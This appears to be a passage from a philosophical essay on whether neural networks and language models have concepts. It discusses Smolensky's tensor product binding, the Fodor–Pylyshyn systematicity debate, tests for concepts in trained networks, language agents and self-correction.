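Could a network's activity have such parts? In 1990 Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a general method for building them. Give each name, and each role a name can play in a sentence, a short list of numbers:

John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1)

subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. The simplest way to combine two names into one pattern is to add their lists, but (1, 0) + (0, 1) gives (1, 1) no matter who loves whom. A network that combined names this way would represent both thoughts with the same pattern.

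Smolensky's method binds each name to its role with an outer product, which multiplies every number in the name by every number in the role. Each number in the name gives one row of the result. John as subject has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Mary as object has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Adding these two results gives the pattern for the whole thought, and the other thought gets a different pattern.

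| Thought | Names added | Bound to roles and added: first row | Bound to roles and added: second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

A network can do this with four units, each of which computes one of the four products and adds it to the total it already holds. It can also recover the subject from the pattern by multiplying each row by the list for "subject", entry by entry, and adding up the products in that row. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the list for John. The same steps applied to the other pattern give (0, 1), the list for Mary.

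Guarini (1996) points out in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that once a network has the lists and can multiply and add them, it can build "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "John loves John" in the same way. The network therefore does not have to learn each thought separately. This offers one answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had asked why anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the others.

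### Are the parts causes?

In the table, the parts are easy to spot, because the first column of each pattern is simply the list for the subject's name. Other lists hide them. Suppose instead that:

John = (0.8, 0.6), Mary = (−0.6, 0.8)

subject = (0.6, 0.8), object = (0.8, −0.6)

"John loves Mary" now has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither name appears in any row or column. The same pattern meant "Mary loves John" with the first set of lists.

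Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990 with two objections that apply to this example. First, there is no unique way to split a pattern of numbers into parts, since countless pairs of patterns have the same sum. Second, a part that is not present cannot cause anything. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the paper and can affect a reader. In a symbol system, the inner symbol for John is likewise present whenever the whole thought is, and the system's next step depends on it. Smolensky's network contains only the total. If processing depends on that total, the supposed parts that we calculate from it have no effect on what the network does.

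Guarini has a good answer to the first objection, which is that a string of letters doesn't have a unique division either. A symbol system splits "Jack loves Jill" into three words, rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", because its mechanisms respond to spaces. A network that multiplies by the lists for subject and object has mechanisms that respond to those roles. In both cases, the way the system processes the whole determines which parts count.

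The objection about causes is harder, but we can test it on the example. If we subtract the outer product for John-as-subject from the hidden pattern, the rows (−0.48, 0.36) and (0.64, −0.48) remain. Asking the network for the subject now returns (0, 0), or nobody, while asking for the object still returns (−0.6, 0.8), which is Mary. Removing one part has changed one answer and not the other, and in any other setting we would call that part a cause. When two people push a stalled car, only their combined force moves it, but each push still makes a difference. Researchers found parts that behave like this in Othello-GPT, where changing the pattern for one square changed the network's predicted moves to match.

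The network's answer about the subject depends only on what it has bound to the subject role, and changing the object doesn't affect that answer. A defender of inner symbols can object that in such cases the total representation causes the answer, and the part is only a useful way of describing it. That may be true if causes must be separate physical things, but the network still responds to the structure of its thoughts.

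Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that nothing about networks in general makes them systematic. An engineer could build a network that can represent that John loves Mary only if it can also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that the comparison is unfair, because "connectionist" covers almost any design, whereas a network built to Smolensky's specification must be systematic in this way. The symbol system with the odd rule about "John" shows that symbols in general do not guarantee systematicity either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that neither side can meet the demand for a guarantee.

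Neither side has fully conceded. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, maintained that Smolensky's solution still did not work. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that counterexamples like Smolensky's do not refute their conclusion. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, restates the challenge as a dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematic thought is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought theory. Guarini denies that Smolensky's network implements a symbol system, because a description in terms of symbols would not match the network's processing step by step.

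This last dispute matters a great deal to psychologists who want a rival theory of the mind, but much less for deciding whether a network has concepts. If a network implements a language of thought, it has one, and by Fodor's own standard it can have concepts. The 1988 argument therefore sets a requirement for networks without showing that they fail to meet it.

### What trained networks do

A designer built the right structure into Smolensky's network, so it doesn't show whether training would produce such structure. Robert Hadley distinguished several grades of systematicity for networks that learn. In the weakest, a network can handle "Mary loves John" even though that sentence was not in its training set. In a stronger grade, it can handle the sentence even though "Mary" was never the subject of a training sentence. In the strongest, it also gets the meaning right, rather than only accepting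 the sentence as grammatical.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, small networks easily reached the weakest grade, but claims about the stronger grades led to long arguments. In 2012 Jansen and Watter got good results with words that had never appeared in training, by giving their network information about how the thing each word refers to looks and feels. In 2018 Loula, Baroni and Lake trained networks to carry out commands in a tiny language. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was not in their training, after learning other commands that used the same words. They did very badly on commands that were longer or shorter than those in training, though someone who understood the parts would have found these commands easy.

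Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked more directly for Fodor's parts. Fodor set five requirements for concepts: they act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, are constituents of thoughts and of one another, are often learned, and are the same for different people. Lovering and Pavlick took it for granted that networks learn and turned the rest into four tests. They generated pictures of shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (such as a ring), one of three shapes (such as an oval), and a clean or fuzzy outline. They tested five image networks, using a probe to find each feature in a network's activity and another method to remove it.

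| Test | What a network had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change its answer when the relevant feature of the picture changes | Passed |
| Reuse | Represent "ring" in the same way in every class that has a ring | Passed |
| Modularity | Keep "oval" and "fuzzy" intact when researchers remove "ring" | Passed |
| Causality | Get worse at naming a class only if researchers remove one of its features | Failed |

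"Grounding" here means only that the network's answers depend on the right features of the picture, so a network could pass the grounding test even if its states had no meaning beyond what we assign them. The modularity test resembles removing the representation of John from Smolensky's pattern and checking that the representation of Mary is still there.

The failure on causality is weak evidence that the parts were present but unused, which would support Fodor and McLaughlin. The removal method deleted only the most prominent trace of a feature, and only traces that a simple weighted sum can detect. A network that kept a second copy of the feature would still have named the pictures correctly. Lovering and Pavlick accept that better tools might change the result.

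The three passes also have a limit, as Lovering and Pavlick point out. Order does not matter in their pictures, because a fuzzy ring of ovals is the same as a ring of fuzzy ovals. A network that simply added its patterns, like the one that produced (1, 1) for both thoughts about John and Mary, could therefore pass every test. The tests showed that these networks reuse parts, but did not test whether they can bind parts to roles.

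The networks of 2018 and 2022 are a poor guide to present language models. Models now write proofs that a proof checker accepts, which requires applying a rule such as "from P and Q, infer P" to expressions they have never seen. *Humanity's First Exam* includes variants that change the objects or layout in a question, which makes it fairly close to a test of systematicity. Even the best models did worse on it when they had to be right every time. A critic might say that someone who could really think a thought should still be able to think it when the mugs in a question are replaced with teapots.

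Fodor and Pylyshyn supply the best reply. Most people cannot understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", though it follows the rules of English. Connectionists had cited such sentences as evidence that people lack a general capacity for grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have the capacity but that memory and attention limit its use, since people do better with more time or a pencil and paper. The best models could solve every family of questions when they had several tries, so the same argument applies to them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found a different gap, between defining a concept and using it. If one inner symbol for "haiku" served both tasks, success at one should make success at the other more likely, but it would not guarantee it, because writing a haiku takes other skills.

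We can't tell from systematic answers alone what produces them. To look for roles inside a language model, researchers could give it the sentence "John loves Mary" and swap only the part of its activity that marks John as the subject with the part that marks Mary as the object. If the model then answered every question about the sentence as though Mary loved John, including questions nobody had used to find those parts, its thoughts would have parts of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn required.

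### Brains, and agents that think in English

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) argues that human brains do not contain symbols of the kind Fodor had in mind. This would matter because people are the one clear case of thinkers with concepts. The paper separates two versions of the language of thought hypothesis that Fodor's opponents and defenders have often failed to distinguish. Both say that some thinking is computation over language-like representations. At a minimum, these representations have parts that act as subject and predicate and combine into sentences, which can themselves be combined. The Classical version adds that the representations and computations are digital, as in an ordinary computer. The Nonclassical version says that they are not, and that the processing responds to many features besides grammatical structure. Piccinini argues that what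 we know about how nervous systems compute rules out the Classical version and supports the Nonclassical one.

A defender of Fodor could reply that digital computers also run on continuously varying voltages, so facts about neurons show only how the brain implements its symbols. Piccinini disagrees, arguing that a system can follow a procedure only if its hardware has components that can carry it out, so evidence about neurons also bears on which procedures the mind follows. If he is right, it would be unreasonable to require a network to contain digital symbols before crediting it with concepts, because people don't have digital symbols either. It would make more sense to look for graded patterns with recombinable parts, such as Smolensky's.

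Piccinini also thinks the evidence supports the hypothesis only for human thought that draws on natural language, which is close to the inner speech we notice in ourselves. Fodor and Pylyshyn, by contrast, expected to find systematic thought throughout the animal kingdom. If Piccinini's limit is right and concepts require a language of thought, then no monkey or parrot has concepts. It seems more reasonable to doubt that requirement than to deny that these animals have concepts.

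Some artificial systems literally store sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss language agents, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant keeps a growing list of English sentences about what it has seen and what it wants. A program passes the important ones to the language model, which writes a plan that guides what the inhabitant does next. One inhabitant, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited others and asked what they would like to do at the party.

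Fodor held that a psychological theory credits something with beliefs and desires if it describes inner states that can be true or false, or satisfied or not, that have causal powers, and that largely behave as common sense says beliefs and desires do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in a language agent's files meet these conditions, and conclude that such agents have a language of thought, which is English. The files can also grow without changing the model that reads them. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks could never have this advantage, since giving an ordinary network more memory means adding units, which changes the machine.

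The agent's files do contain sentences, but the conclusion that its thinking takes place there is less convincing. If a file says that John loves Mary, the words have no effect until the language model reads them. A model that confused subjects with objects would lead the agent to comfort the wrong person, even if the file was correct. Fodor and Pylyshyn require the processing to respond to the structure of the symbols. Here the model does the processing, so the question is still whether its own internal activity keeps track of who loves whom. Fodor also meant the language of thought to explain how anyone can learn English. English sentences in a file can't explain that, because the model must already understand English to use them.

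But people who work something out in a notebook are in a similar position, and we don't deny that the sentences help them think. If an agent saves the correction "What I took for a tree by the gate is a lamp post", the sentence has parts, so the agent can combine it with other things it knows, such as that the gate needs better lighting.

### "That was not a tree"

Simple self-correction does not need combinable parts. In the lamp post example, the tree network's monitor rejected an answer with a single number that counted against it. That number was a verdict on the answer because it applied to that answer and could change it, and it was about trees if the monitor was grounded. We would report the verdict as "That was not a tree", which has separate words for the object, the kind and "not". We can't infer from this that the verdict has those parts, just as a node labelled "A and B" need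 not contain a node for A.

Having a concept soon requires sentence-like structure when the mistakes a network must detect become less simple. Suppose a network can name 1,000 kinds of thing. Engineers could give it a separate monitor for each kind, but it might learn to reject "beech" and still be unable to reject "oak", because it would learn each correction separately. A single monitor that can reject whichever answer the network has just given has to combine one verdict with many different answers, which is already a modest form of recombination.

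Correcting mistakes about relations requires more structure. Someone who thinks that John loves Mary may find out that Mary loves John instead. A network that merely adds the names represents both thoughts as (1, 1), so the correction would leave its representation unchanged. A network that binds names to roles can hold the first pattern, compare it with the evidence and replace it with the second. This kind of self-correction therefore depends on the kind of structure Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. A monitor added to a network without that structure could not correct such mistakes, however accurate its evidence.

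To learn a general lesson from a mistake, a network must also be able to represent the generalisation, which Barnden, in *Connectionism, Generalization and Propositional Attitudes*, distinguishes from generalising its responses. The tree network might learn to reject "tree" for every lamp post without having any state that means "lamp posts are not trees". It then couldn't pass that generalisation to another process, such as one that decides whether a street with only lamp posts qualifies for a tree-planting grant. Barnden considers a workaround in which the network imagines an unspecified lamp post, by activating the features of one with no photograph present, and checks whether it outputs "tree". But most networks can't do this, and it relies on the independence from the present stimulus that Camp requires.

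Barnden also points out that a thinker must be able to understand a general claim without believing it. If a visitor says that lamp posts are trees, the network should be able to represent the visitor's belief without starting to classify photographs of lamp posts as trees. It therefore shouldn't store the remark by changing the weights it uses to classify photographs. A thinker also needs this ability when it looks back on its own mistakes, because it has to represent a belief it no longer holds.

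A theory of concepts could therefore consistently require both structure and self-correction, since structure concerns how a concept enters into thoughts and self-correction concerns whether its user can find out that a thought is wrong. But the two conditions can lead to different conclusions about some simple creatures. Imagine an animal whose only thought about leopards is that one is here, and which catches its false alarms and gets better at avoiding them. Allen's criteria would give us good reason to credit it with a concept of a leopard. Evans's constraint would rule this out if the animal had other concepts, such as that of sleeping, and still could not think that a leopard was asleep. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not settle this disagreement, because it starts from thinkers who can already think that John loves Mary.
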